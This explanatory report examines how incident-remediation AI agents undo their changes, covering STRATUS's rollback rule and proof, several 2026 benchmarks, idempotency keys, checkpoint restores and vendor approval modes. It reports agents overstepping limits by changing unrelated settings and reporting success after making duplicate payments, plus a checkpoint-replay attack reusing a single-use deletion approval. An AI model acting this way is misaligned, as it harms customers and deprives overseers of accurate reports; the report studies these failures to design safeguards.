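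*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 incidents in more realistic applications, for a total of 3,000 runs, and checked each repair in two ways. The recovery check measures whether the service has recovered while traffic continues. The safety check restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks whether data is intact and whether the agent changed only what it was allowed to. The best configuration passed both checks in 64.3% of its runs. Across all runs, 2,129 repairs passed the recovery check, but 990 of those (almost half) failed the safety check.

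Some agents also spoiled repairs that were already correct. In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, yet 672 of them failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. Most of the others failed the safety check, often because the agent went on to change something it had already fixed, for example by raising a connection limit until it was too high.

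### How STRATUS makes an attempt

STRATUS divides the work among four agents. The detection agent watches for failures, and the diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause. Neither can change anything. The mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out, and the undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. An ordinary program with fixed rules decides which agent runs next.

To judge a repair, STRATUS needs a measure of how badly the system is doing. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

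μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|,

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service promises (such as a promise that 99.9% of requests will succeed), and |L| the lost capacity, counted in unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. If the whole system is unavailable, its severity is infinite.

Suppose the web shop chooses weights of 1 for alerts, 4 for broken promises and 3 for lost capacity. With two alerts and one broken promise, the severity is 2 + 4 = 6. If a repair clears both alerts but puts one of the three servers out of action, the severity rises to 4 + 3 = 7. If lost capacity had a weight of 1 instead, the same repair would lower the severity to 5. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which repairs the agent may keep.

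An attempt has three steps:

1. **Checkpoint:** the mitigation agent records the current state.
2. **Attempt:** it carries out its plan, using at most 20 commands.
3. **Keep or undo:** it measures the severity again. If the system hasn't crashed and the severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues call this rule Transactional No-Regression (TNR). They chose the limit of 20 steps after trying limits from 3 to 30 on a set of test problems. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved none of the problems with a limit of 3 and about 54% with a limit of 10, and the results barely improved beyond 15.

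After keeping an attempt, STRATUS continues until the original alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and all the components are running. In one test, every Pod looked healthy after the first attempt, but 115 of 117 trial requests failed. STRATUS then found that a service was starting the wrong program file and corrected it. The next 120 requests all succeeded. Kubernetes alone would have missed this fault for the same reason it might have missed the web shop's faulty checkout.

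If the checks fail, STRATUS plans another repair, up to nine more times. It keeps information about what went wrong after undoing the changes, so it can avoid repeating the mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) applies a similar idea to general-purpose agents, but lets the language model decide when to roll back and requires it to give a reason, whereas STRATUS follows a fixed rule.

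The TNR rule allows STRATUS to keep changes that don't help, as long as they do no measurable harm. In one SREGym incident, the fault was a missing setting in a shop's front end, but STRATUS noticed a low memory limit on another service and raised that instead. The severity would probably have stayed the same, so the rule would let the new limit stand. After several such attempts, an engineer might find half a dozen unexplained changes. In the experiments as Chen and colleagues describe them, STRATUS returns to the original state after an unsuccessful attempt, which is stricter than the rule and keeps these changes from accumulating.

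### Undoing commands in reverse order

STRATUS saves the earlier state of each Kubernetes object it changes and puts it on a stack, a list from which a program takes the newest entry first. Suppose the agent raises a service's memory limit from 256 MB to 512 MB and then to 1,024 MB. The stack then contains 256 MB at the bottom and 512 MB on top. To undo both changes, the undo agent sets the limit to 512 MB and then to 256 MB. If it used the opposite order, the limit would end at 512 MB, with the first change still in place.

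To restore an object, the undo agent gives Kubernetes the saved state as the new desired state, and the controllers change the object to match. This resembles `kubectl rollout undo`, but it isn't limited to the Pod template. If the remediation agent has edited a separate settings object, the stack should contain the old settings too. The undo agent works through the stack mechanically and always goes back to the start of the attempt. Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model can choose to undo only some of the changes.

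This works only for commands that have an undo, so STRATUS rejects the others or converts them. If the mitigation agent tries to delete a file, the tool moves the file to a backup volume instead. This still frees space on a full disk, a common reason for deleting log files during an incident. STRATUS doesn't allow the agent to delete a namespace, a named group of Kubernetes objects, because that would delete everything in the group. A saga could use a compensating action in some of these cases, but TNR requires exact restoration.

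STRATUS also blocks commands that are hard to check. The agent can't chain commands together or open an interactive session, where it would wait forever for input. With GPT-4o, about one command in ten would otherwise have hung. Where Kubernetes supports it, STRATUS tells the agent to do a dry run first.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may miss some destructive commands, and that a perfect undo is difficult for data inside an application and for effects outside the cluster. Under this system, the web shop's agent could safely change the number of Pods, but a command that corrected the forty wrong delivery charges would need its own undo.

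### Why the severity can't rise

The proof that STRATUS can't make things worse starts from three assumptions:

- **One writer:** only one agent at a time can change the system. STRATUS enforces this with a lock.
- **Faithful undo:** if U is the undo operation, then U(s_after) = s_before. Undoing an attempt restores the recorded state exactly.
- **Bounded length:** an attempt has at most K commands, and K is 20.

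Let b be the severity when the detection agent first records the failure. Chen and colleagues look only at the states between attempts, which they call externally visible, and claim that the severity in each is at most b.

The proof is by induction. The claim is true at the start, when the severity is exactly b. Now suppose that it is true in some visible state s, so that μ(s) ≤ b. One of three things happens next:

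- An agent reads some information. This changes nothing, so the severity is still μ(s).
- The mitigation agent makes an attempt and STRATUS keeps it. The rule allows this only if the new severity is at most μ(s), which is at most b.
- The mitigation agent makes an attempt and the undo agent reverses it. By the second assumption, the system is back in state s.

The claim is therefore also true in the next visible state, and so in every later one. The same argument shows that severity never rises from one visible state to the next, so STRATUS can't lose progress it made in an earlier attempt.

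The proof doesn't need the third assumption. The limit on commands is there to keep the agent from holding the lock and changing the system for too long before anyone checks the result.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with four repairs and made-up severities:

| Repair | Commands | Severity during the attempt | Decision | Visible severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a faulty machine | Close it to new Pods, move its Pods away, change the number of copies | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep | 12 → 9 |
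| Upgrade a service | Stop every copy, change the version, start three copies | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep | 15 → 11 |
| Upgrade with a bad image | The same | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 → 15 |
| Quick fix | One command | 15 → x | Keep if x ≤ 15 | At most 15 |

The severity rises at first in both upgrades because the agent has to stop the service before changing it. An agent that gave up as soon as severity rose would abandon the good upgrade along with the bad one, so STRATUS waits until the end of the attempt to decide whether to undo it.

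### What the proof leaves out

Customers are affected by the states during an attempt, even though the other agents can't see them. While the agent upgrades a service by stopping every copy, nobody can use that service, but the visible severity goes straight from 15 to 11. A limit of 20 commands doesn't contain this harm very well, because a single command can take several minutes to take effect. Adding a time limit in minutes would help.

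The proof also assumes that only the agents can change the system. In a real incident, traffic may grow or a queue may fill while the agent is only reading logs, so severity can rise above b without any mistake by STRATUS. If this happens during an attempt, STRATUS may undo a good repair. It may also keep a useless one because the service recovered by itself, as happened in a sizeable share of incidents in Microsoft's studies. The lock doesn't prevent these outside changes because it applies only to STRATUS's own agents, not to engineers, customers or other automation.

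A severity score reflects only the problems it was designed to count. Suppose the web shop's checkout fails for 20% of requests, which sets off one alert and breaks one promise. If a repair raises the failure rate to 60%, there is still one alert and one broken promise, so the severity is the same and STRATUS keeps the repair. A repair that made the shop record more wrong delivery charges wouldn't change the score either, because the shop has no alert for them.

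Incident-Arena's recovery check measures errors, delays and completed requests, which is close to what the severity score measures, so STRATUS would probably have kept most of the 990 repairs that passed this check but failed the safety check. It could catch more of them by restarting the repaired service before deciding whether to keep the repair, and by comparing the agent's changes with a list of permitted ones. The restart would briefly disrupt the service, but it is better to learn that a repair doesn't survive a restart while the agent can still undo it.

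Faithful undo is the most demanding assumption, and researchers have since tested how far it holds. If undo fails, the third case of the proof also fails, and the agent may start its next attempt from an unrecorded state.

### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that creates faults in demonstration applications on Kubernetes. Thirteen of its problems require a repair. All the systems in this table used GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

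| System | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| AIOpsLab's reference agent | 6 of 13 (46.2%) | 223 seconds | $0.21 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, and it was slower and slightly more expensive than the full system. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs made the system being repaired worse, so later attempts had more to fix. The full system also needed retries, making at least one on more than 80% of the problems and at least five on more than 30%.

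Thirteen problems is a very small sample. If the three that STRATUS solved without undo were among the nine it solved with undo, the two versions differ on six problems, all in favour of undo. Six coin tosses would all land the same way about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the problems are less independent than coin tosses. They cover only nine kinds of fault, because three involve a wrong port number and two other faults appear twice each.

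The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The system solved 69.2% of the problems at a temperature of zero, but only between 33.3% and 56.4% at four higher temperatures with the same undo. All of these are above 23.1%, so undo probably helps, but the benefit may be smaller than the table suggests.

The comparison with the reference agent is weaker evidence about undo because the two systems differ in many ways. With a single attempt, STRATUS solved fewer problems than the reference agent, so its advantage must come from retrying with undo rather than from better first repairs.

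STRATUS took almost four times as long as the reference agent and cost about four times as much. Its average cost is misleading, though, because one problem, in which storage settings were missing after a redeployment, cost $6.70, or 59% of the total. The other twelve cost $0.39 on average.

For most companies the extra ten minutes matter far more than the extra 67 cents. Suppose an engineer takes over whenever the agent fails and needs 75 minutes to fix the problem, the fix-forward time in the earlier model. The expected outage with STRATUS is 13.5 + 0.308 × 75 ≈ 37 minutes, compared with 3.7 + 0.538 × 75 ≈ 44 minutes for the reference agent. STRATUS has the shorter expected outage whenever the engineer needs more than about 43 minutes. This calculation assumes the engineer finds the system as it was before the agent started, which is optimistic for the reference agent because it doesn't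 undo its failed repairs.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems both with and without undo, but only 2 when limited to a single attempt. In eight of the problems, restarting the affected Pods removed the fault, because the program that created it didn't recognise the new Pods. STRATUS restarted the failing Pods one after another until the alerts cleared. Restarts end some real incidents, but they wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting or a broken disk.

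The ITBench result also shows when an agent doesn't need undo. About 44% of STRATUS's changes on ITBench were mistakes that were easy to spot and correct, such as switching a program to an image that didn't exist. The agent saw the error on its next attempt and fixed it with another change instead of rolling back. Undo is more useful when a failed repair does damage that the agent doesn't notice or doesn't connect with its own change.

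### The same design with a newer model

SREGym provides the best available evidence of how this design performs with a 2026 model. Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS and Claude Code, a general coding agent without STRATUS's undo, both with Sonnet 4.6. They ran every incident three times without noise and three times with noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as another Pod crashing and restarting.

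| Incidents mitigated | STRATUS | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| All 90, without noise | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| All 90, with noise | 61.1% | 76.3% |
| 34 from older benchmarks, without noise | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| 13 with new kinds of failure, without noise | 59.0% | 74.4% |
| 13 with new kinds of failure, with noise | 30.8% | 76.9% |

Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's high score in the first row to its ability to undo and retry. They may be right, but STRATUS leads Claude Code by only 2.9 points, or eight runs out of 270, and the two systems differ in much more than undo. Four of the researchers also worked on STRATUS, so they may have been inclined to credit its design. To measure how much undo contributes, someone would have to run STRATUS on these incidents with undo switched off, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

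STRATUS leads most clearly on incidents from AIOpsLab and ITBench, the benchmarks its developers first tested it on. Claude Code did better on the new kinds of failure, which include disk errors and self-sustaining overloads. There are only 13 of these, but they are closer to what engineers face in production than a single wrong setting in a quiet system.

Noise hurt STRATUS badly but had little effect on how often Claude Code succeeded. One reason is that STRATUS depends on retries and loses much of its advantage when it has no time for them. With noise, it often reached the 30-minute limit, and after a wrong diagnosis it averaged only 1.6 attempts instead of 3.8. The version with Kimi K2.5 may have had the same problem, since it took 22 minutes per incident on average and made fewer than two attempts, even after a wrong diagnosis.

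Noise could also cause the check at the end of an attempt to give the wrong result. Clark and colleagues added two disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes, so at least one was present between 40% and 80% of the time. If an unrelated Pod is down when STRATUS checks the system, a successful repair can look like a failure. Measuring the severity several times over a few minutes would make this less likely, but customers would wait longer whenever the repair really had failed.

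Without noise, STRATUS used about 812,000 tokens per incident, compared with 1.47 million for Claude Code, mainly because it filters logs and measurements before passing them to the model. Tokens are the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Retrying with undo therefore doesn't have to make an agent more expensive than its competitors, although it did in the GPT-4o tests.

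## How an agent's undo can fail

The proof that STRATUS can't leave a service worse off assumes that an undo restores the recorded state exactly. The assumption is reasonable for a Kubernetes setting, because the agent can save the old value and put it back. It is much less safe for payments, customers' data and other companies' services. Most of the remedies require changes to the system under repair, and a better model can only partly replace those changes.

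### Lost replies

Suppose the web shop's agent is refunding the forty customers with wrong delivery charges. It sends the first refund to the payment service and gets no reply for 30 seconds. Either the request never arrived, or the service paid the refund and the confirmation got lost. If the agent assumes that the refund failed, it won't try to undo a payment that went through. If it tries the refund again, the customer may get the money twice.

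An undo command can also cause an error if the agent repeats it after a lost reply. Suppose an agent adds 5 mugs to the stock count by mistake, then subtracts 5 to undo it. If the reply confirming the subtraction gets lost and the agent subtracts 5 again, the count ends up 5 too low. Setting a memory limit back to 256 MB is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, so the agent can safely repeat it. Lost replies are therefore less dangerous for the settings STRATUS restores than for stock counts and payments.

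The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. The agent might send the refund with the key `refund-4711` and reuse that key for every retry. The payment service stores the key with the result. If the key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying again, so the agent can retry until it gets a response.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with lost replies. Each of the 2,880 trials in the main study ran a task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault in which the service made the change but its reply never reached the agent. Agents completed the task in 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the run with the fault also succeeded 46.7% of the time. The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, so the researchers repeated it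 with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

| Tasks completed | Small open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fault | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Plain retry | 42.8% | 21.5% |
| Retry, with the agent's own log of past calls | 43.9% | 21.9% |
| Retry with keys, which some services support | 53.5% | 33.2% |
| Retry with keys, which all services support | Not tested | 97.2% |

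Plain retrying repeated the change in 53.3% of trials with the small models and 58.4% with the commercial ones. Keys helped only in the three of 12 workflows where the service recognised them, and there every agent that could do the task also recovered from the fault. In five others, resending a request always repeated the change. Adding key support to all 12 workflows eliminated the duplicates. The sample is small, but the rise from 33.2% to 97.2% is very large, and it came from changing the services rather than the models.

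Strong models can also avoid many duplicates by checking whether a change happened before they retry it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran almost 26,000 simulated tasks with nine models and injected various faults. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, made a duplicate in 0.5% of the cases where a confirmation got lost, because they usually checked first.

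Checking for an existing refund doesn't help if the first request is still on its way. The agent finds no refund and sends another request, and both go through. The same six models made duplicates in 56% of these cases. They did so in 74% of cases where the network delivered a request twice, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check. These rates apply only after such a fault. If one request in 1,000 were delayed like this, a 56% rate would mean one duplicate in about 1,800 requests.

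Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent's rule guarantees that it completes the refund within time T whenever the first request has vanished. The agent must then send a second request by time T. If the first request is instead delayed by more than T, the agent has seen exactly the same things up to that point, so it also sends a second request, and the customer gets two refunds.

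Waiting before the check works if the delay has a short, known limit. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, agents that waited two minutes completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even agents that waited an hour did so in only 84% of tasks, and the average task took 50 minutes. With keys, agents got 92% of tasks right in about one minute.

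When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of tasks with a fault, and the share with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second. The software around the model could prevent both mistakes by attaching one key to each intended action. The service still has to store the keys for at least as long as a delayed copy might take to arrive. The web shop can add key storage to its own database but not to another company's payment service.

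A fault halfway through a change is harder to handle. Sah and colleagues tested this on four multi-step workflows. Retrying failed every time, with or without idempotency keys, because a key for each call doesn't record how much of the change is complete. Checking the system's state before retrying worked in only one of the four, a cloud deployment where the agent could see that the new service already existed. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further command, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it. The system under repair has to either make such changes all at once, as a database transaction does, or let the agent see and clean up a half-finished change.

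### Restoring the agent's memory without undoing its actions

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of an agent's conversation and working memory so that the agent can continue after a crash. If the agent pays a bill and then crashes, the framework may restore a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent's memory then has no record of the payment, even though the bill has been paid.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob, who also controls a service the agent uses to confirm the receipt. Bob makes the service return a malformed answer, which crashes the agent. After being restored to an earlier state, the agent sends the $500 again. The bank checks for duplicates by reference number, but the language model generates a new one, so the bank treats the second transfer as new. In the researchers' simulation, all ten restores led to a second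 payment, compared with none in ten runs without a restore.

An ordinary program would usually send the same request again, and the bank would recognise it. A language model can word its request differently each time, even at temperature zero, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. An idempotency key therefore prevents a duplicate only if it survives the restore. The software around the model can calculate the key from the task and the details of the request, as it did in UndoBench. But if the shop owes a customer two separate refunds of $20, both requests get the same key and the bank ignores the second.

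Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use code. After a restore, the agent has the code again, and a dishonest employee can tell it to delete someone else's data. This attack worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the code was genuine, but never when the service kept a list of used codes. A company that lets an agent take irreversible actions with approval needs such a list.

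To prevent repeated actions, Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose a log of outside effects, stored where a restore can't change it. If the restored agent tries to repeat a payment, the log returns the old result without paying again. If the agent tries something different, such as paying another person, the log blocks it until somebody confirms that this is a new action. They had not built this system when they published. The design relies on a second language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a system called Crab already uses saved responses to keep restored agents from repeating completed actions.

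STRATUS largely avoids the problem because it undoes its changes but keeps its notes about them. The problem could still occur if STRATUS itself crashed and restarted from a checkpoint older than its last command.

Restoring an agent's earlier state is often not enough, even when the agent hasn't changed any outside system. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the first mistake would have been enough in 95 failed runs. They concluded that it would have been in 35. In 56, the mistake was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made it again. Nobody reran the agents to check these judgements. None of the runs changed an outside system, so the study doesn't measure how often a restored agent repeats a payment.

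Wang and colleagues also compared several recovery systems from 2026 and found that all of them still depend on the outside service once an action has taken effect. One system, Cordon, avoids some of this dependence by holding outgoing actions in a queue until it has checked them together. The web shop could do the same with refunds and emails, which can wait a few minutes, but it couldn't delay moving traffic away from a broken server. Research on this subject is fairly thin. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works and found more on how agents store and retrieve information than on how to recover from errors in it.

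### Missing compensating actions

Refunds and bookings need compensating actions, which someone has to define. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds compensation to an existing agent framework. RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it where that might help, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reverses all the logged calls, starting with the newest. Developers can register a compensating action in the agent's configuration or in the tool's description. If they haven't, RAC uses a language model to find one.

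If the model can't find a way to undo a tool's action either, RAC assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error would interrupt harmless work. For example, a command that prints a line of text has no undo command and doesn't need one. But RAC makes the same assumption about a tool that sends an email or drops a column, so a rollback can appear complete when it isn't. Waghmare and Sufi instead classify unknown tools as irreversible. This causes more unnecessary interruptions, but it is the better default for an agent with access to a production system.

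Even a complete set of compensating actions doesn't guarantee a rollback. In RAC's published algorithm, the rollback stops with an error at the first compensating action that fails, without undoing any of the earlier steps. RAC also can't undo only part of a task. If an agent has made three useful repairs and the fourth fails permanently, RAC reverses all four.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With RAC and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent succeeded in two of three runs. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, it failed in all three, which the researchers attribute to hallucinations. Three runs are too few to show that the stronger model is worse. RAC succeeded in every run of two other tests with unexpected failures, so it isn't generally unreliable. The researchers don't report booking results with human-registered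 compensating actions, so we don't know how much those would have helped.

The remedy depends mostly on the tools' developers. A booking service, for example, has to offer a cancellation command and return the booking number that the command needs. Its developers should register the booking and cancellation commands as a pair and mark the tools that only read information. The agent's software can then distinguish tools that don't need an undo from those that need one but lack it.

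### Changes by other people

An agent's information may be out of date by the time it acts. Suppose an agent changes a jacket's price from $120 to $12, and a colleague then corrects it to $110. If the agent undoes its change by restoring the price to $120, it will erase the colleague's correction.

The database can check for this as part of the update. Suppose it gives each product a version number that rises with every edit, and the agent's edit produced version 17. The undo could then take either of two forms:

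```sql
-- only if nobody has edited the product since
UPDATE products SET price = 120 WHERE id = 88 AND version = 17;

-- only if the wrong price is still there
UPDATE products SET price = 120 WHERE id = 88 AND price = 12;
```

Both commands protect the colleague's correction. If she has only fixed a typo in the description, the first command does nothing, so the wrong price stays. The second restores the price and keeps her edit.

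*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared such checks on 16 kinds of operation in a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. Another program changed the data just before the agent's write took effect. Some changes made the agent's action unsafe and others were harmless. The paper tested ordinary actions rather than undos, but an undo is also a write and faces the same risk.

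| Check at the moment of writing | Unsafe actions carried out, as a share of all attempts | Safe actions blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Nothing in the database has changed | 0% | 100% |
| The row has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| The conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 0% |

Checking first and then writing with a separate command was no better than not checking when a change was deliberately timed to fall between the two steps. When changes arrived at random, this method let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, so a company might run it for months without noticing the problem.

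A version check also depends on where the version number comes from. When the check used the number that a language model had included in its request, 4.9% of the writes were unsafe. Some small models often gave the wrong number, which sometimes matched the new version by chance. No writes were unsafe when the surrounding software stored the number itself.

Checking the conditions looks best in the table, but it works only if somebody has listed all of them. The researchers tried five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and the condition check missed all five. The version check caught three, because those changes affected the same row. In one of the two it missed, a new job started using a file just before the agent deleted it, and this was recorded in another database table.

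Adding that table to the delete command's conditions helped only if the job had already finished recording its use of the file. If the two commands overlapped, the agent still deleted the file every time. Making both programs lock the file's row before doing anything fixed this and added about 0.2 milliseconds to a deletion. But the fix works only if every program that might use the file takes the same lock, which a company can't achieve by changing the agent alone.

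When the database blocks a write, it should also tell the agent why. In a test with four small models, agents retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given possibly outdated data. The rate fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was.

### Damage the severity score misses

An agent may never undo a harmful action because its checks don't detect the damage. STRATUS's severity score, for example, doesn't count lost data. Suppose the shop's database is full and the agent frees space by deleting last month's orders. The errors stop, the alerts clear and the severity falls, so under the rule STRATUS keeps the repair. If the agent then discards its saved copies, it can't restore the orders when a customer later asks about one.

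An agent's own report is a poor way to score its work. The Replit agent was wrong about whether a rollback would work, and in Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the tasks in which they had made a duplicate. They saw no error when the network delivered a request twice, and when a request was delayed, they had often checked before it went through. A benchmark that grades only the agent's final answer would count many of these runs as successes, so Li's tests and UndoBench both kept a separate record of every change.

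An agent may also undo a good repair because another fault keeps the alert active. Tian and colleagues tested agents on applications with several simultaneous faults, and between 39% and 76% of the alerts, depending on the application, matched more than one active fault. They therefore counted a repair only if the agent had acted on an affected service and other evidence then showed that the fault was gone.

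The shop can detect lost orders by comparing its data with a record that the agent can't change. For example, the payment service has its own list of payments, each of which should match exactly one order. A payment without an order suggests a deletion, and two payments for one order suggest a duplicate. The database can also log the old and new contents of every row that changes, as the database in the PostgreSQL tests did. This log would help the shop find and reverse the damage, but it slows every write and stores another copy of customers' data.

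Each check finds only the kind of damage it was written for. Matching payments to orders would not have revealed the forty wrong delivery charges if customers had paid the amounts shown on their orders. The shop would have had to compare each charge with its price list to find them.

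## What it costs to limit agents to reversible actions

Limiting an agent to reversible actions prevents some damage, but it also prevents some repairs. If only an irreversible action would end an incident, the agent has to hand the incident to a person, and customers wait in the meantime. The limit is worthwhile if the damage it prevents would be worse than the delay. How long customers wait depends on how the company applies the limit.

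### Four policies

The table shows what each of the four basic policies would let an agent do after the web shop's faulty release, which left forty wrong delivery charges in the database.

| Policy | Roll back the release | Correct the charges in the database | Send the refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions only | Yes | No, a person does it | No, a person does it |
| Approval for the rest | Yes | Once a person approves | Once a person approves |
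| Saving state first | Yes | Yes, after copying the old charges | No, a person does it |
| No limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Correcting a charge overwrites the old value, so it isn't reversible by itself. If the agent copies the old charges first, someone can restore them. A copy doesn't help with refunds, because the money has left the shop's account. A company can also combine policies, so that the agent copies what it can and asks about everything else.

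### What existing systems allow

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system that mostly follows the approval policy. It watches a company's login records for intruders who move from machine to machine with stolen credentials. Without human approval, the system can gather evidence, and it can quarantine an inbox or end a login session once a second language model has checked the evidence. It needs an analyst's approval to wipe data or destroy a credential. The system has to write a rollback script for every action it proposes, and it first tries countermeasures on a simulated copy of the network.

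The paper contradicts itself on how much the system may do alone. One passage requires a person to approve every change to the infrastructure, which would leave the system free only to gather evidence. The paper also lists disconnecting a computer from the network as irreversible, although someone can reconnect it. There is still a good reason to require approval, because disconnecting the wrong server is very disruptive. The tests measured how well the system recognises intruders, not how well it contains them. About one in eleven of its alarms was false, so it makes sense to prefer reversible countermeasures.

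Microsoft and Amazon sell remediation agents that are limited by criteria other than reversibility. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent has two modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and then reports it. Microsoft advises customers to choose a mode based on how critical the system is and how far they trust the agent with the task, not on whether the action can be undone. In Review mode, the agent needs approval to restart an app, which may interrupt service for 30 to 60 seconds, but it can send an email, which is irreversible, without approval unless the customer has added a separate check.

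The agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its account has permission for, and Microsoft's examples include granting access rights. In October 2025, Microsoft wrote that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. By mid-2026, new incident response plans defaulted to Autonomous, which has less oversight than the Review setting Microsoft still recommended for production incidents.

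In December 2025, AWS was advising customers to give AWS DevOps Agent (called AWS Ops Agent by December 2026) read-only permissions. According to AWS's *What's new*, from 25 August 2026 the agent could also make changes at an operator's request. This feature is off by default, and an operator has to approve each change.

AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the standard set of permissions for these changes, allowed just ten operations in June. In August, AWS replaced it with a version that allows almost every operation outside nine identity and account services. These permissions are only an upper limit, because for each approved change the agent receives temporary permission for that one operation, and only if it is on a list AWS maintains. Even with approval, the agent will not delete resources such as servers and database tables, because AWS thinks operators should do that themselves.

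*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) describes two tests of the feature three days after its release. Takayama first removed a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent planned to add the rule back, but AWS blocked this because the operation wasn't on the list of allowed operations. Removing the rule again would have undone the repair, so the list ruled out a reversible action. In the second test, the agent restored a missing network route after Takayama clicked "Approve", and the application recovered.

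AWS has since added instructions for running a mitigation plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling back its changes, according to the 2 December 2026 entry in its *Document history*. Neither company sorts actions by whether they can be undone, although AWS's ban on deletion comes close.

### Three repairs that may need an irreversible step

Suppose a thief has the key that the web shop's program uses to reach its file storage. Disabling the key locks the thief out as quickly as permanently deleting it, and the shop can enable it again if the alarm was false. An agent that may disable keys but not delete them therefore gives up very little. Either way, the shop's own program also loses access until somebody gives it a new key.

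Automatic undo would be dangerous here. An agent that followed STRATUS's rule might disable the stolen key, see the shop's errors increase, decide that the repair had failed, and enable the key again, letting the thief back in. The company could prevent this by requiring a person to approve enabling a disabled key. The agent also needs permission to disable keys. AWS's standard permissions exclude the service that manages keys, so an agent with only those permissions can neither disable nor delete a stolen key.

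Failing over to a replica that lacks the latest writes is harder to replace with a reversible action. Suppose a larger shop takes ten orders a minute, and its main database stops responding when the replica is 30 seconds behind. If the agent fails over, about five paid orders will be missing from the replica. Once the replica starts taking new orders, neither copy is complete, as happened at GitHub in 2018.

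Whether the agent should fail over depends on how long the main database will be down. Suppose each missing order costs the shop $200 in refunds and staff time, and each minute of downtime costs $200 in lost profit. Failing over then costs about $1,000, as much as five minutes of downtime. If the main database is back in two minutes, waiting would have been better. If it is down for an hour, failing over saves about $11,000. It's possible that nobody knows how long the outage will last when the agent has to decide.

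Saving state first doesn't help, because the agent can't copy the latest orders from a database that isn't responding. The agent could give customers read-only access to the replica, so they can look at products but not buy anything. This is fully reversible because nobody writes to the replica, but the shop still loses its sales. The company can reduce this loss by approving an exception in advance. For example, it could allow the agent to fail over after five minutes if the replica is less than a minute behind.

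The last example is a full disk, which can stop a database from accepting orders. Deleting old log files frees space within seconds. STRATUS would move them to another volume instead. At 100 MB a second, moving 200 GB takes 33 minutes, but the database can start working again after the first 5 GB have moved, which takes 50 seconds. If the database needs another 1 GB a minute, the agent frees space about six times as fast as the database fills it. The reversible method delays recovery by about a minute, provided there is room on another volume.

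That minute is worthwhile because the agent may choose the wrong file. A database's transaction log can look like an ordinary log file, but the database may not start without it. If there is no room elsewhere, the agent could delete files that the system can create or download again, such as a cache. A ban on all deletion would prevent this repair for no benefit, as with CrowdStrike's faulty file.

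### Waiting for a person

The time it takes to reach a person is easy to overlook. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that supposedly includes human approval, but they stop measuring when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. If the analyst looks at it ten minutes later, those six seconds are a small part of the total delay.

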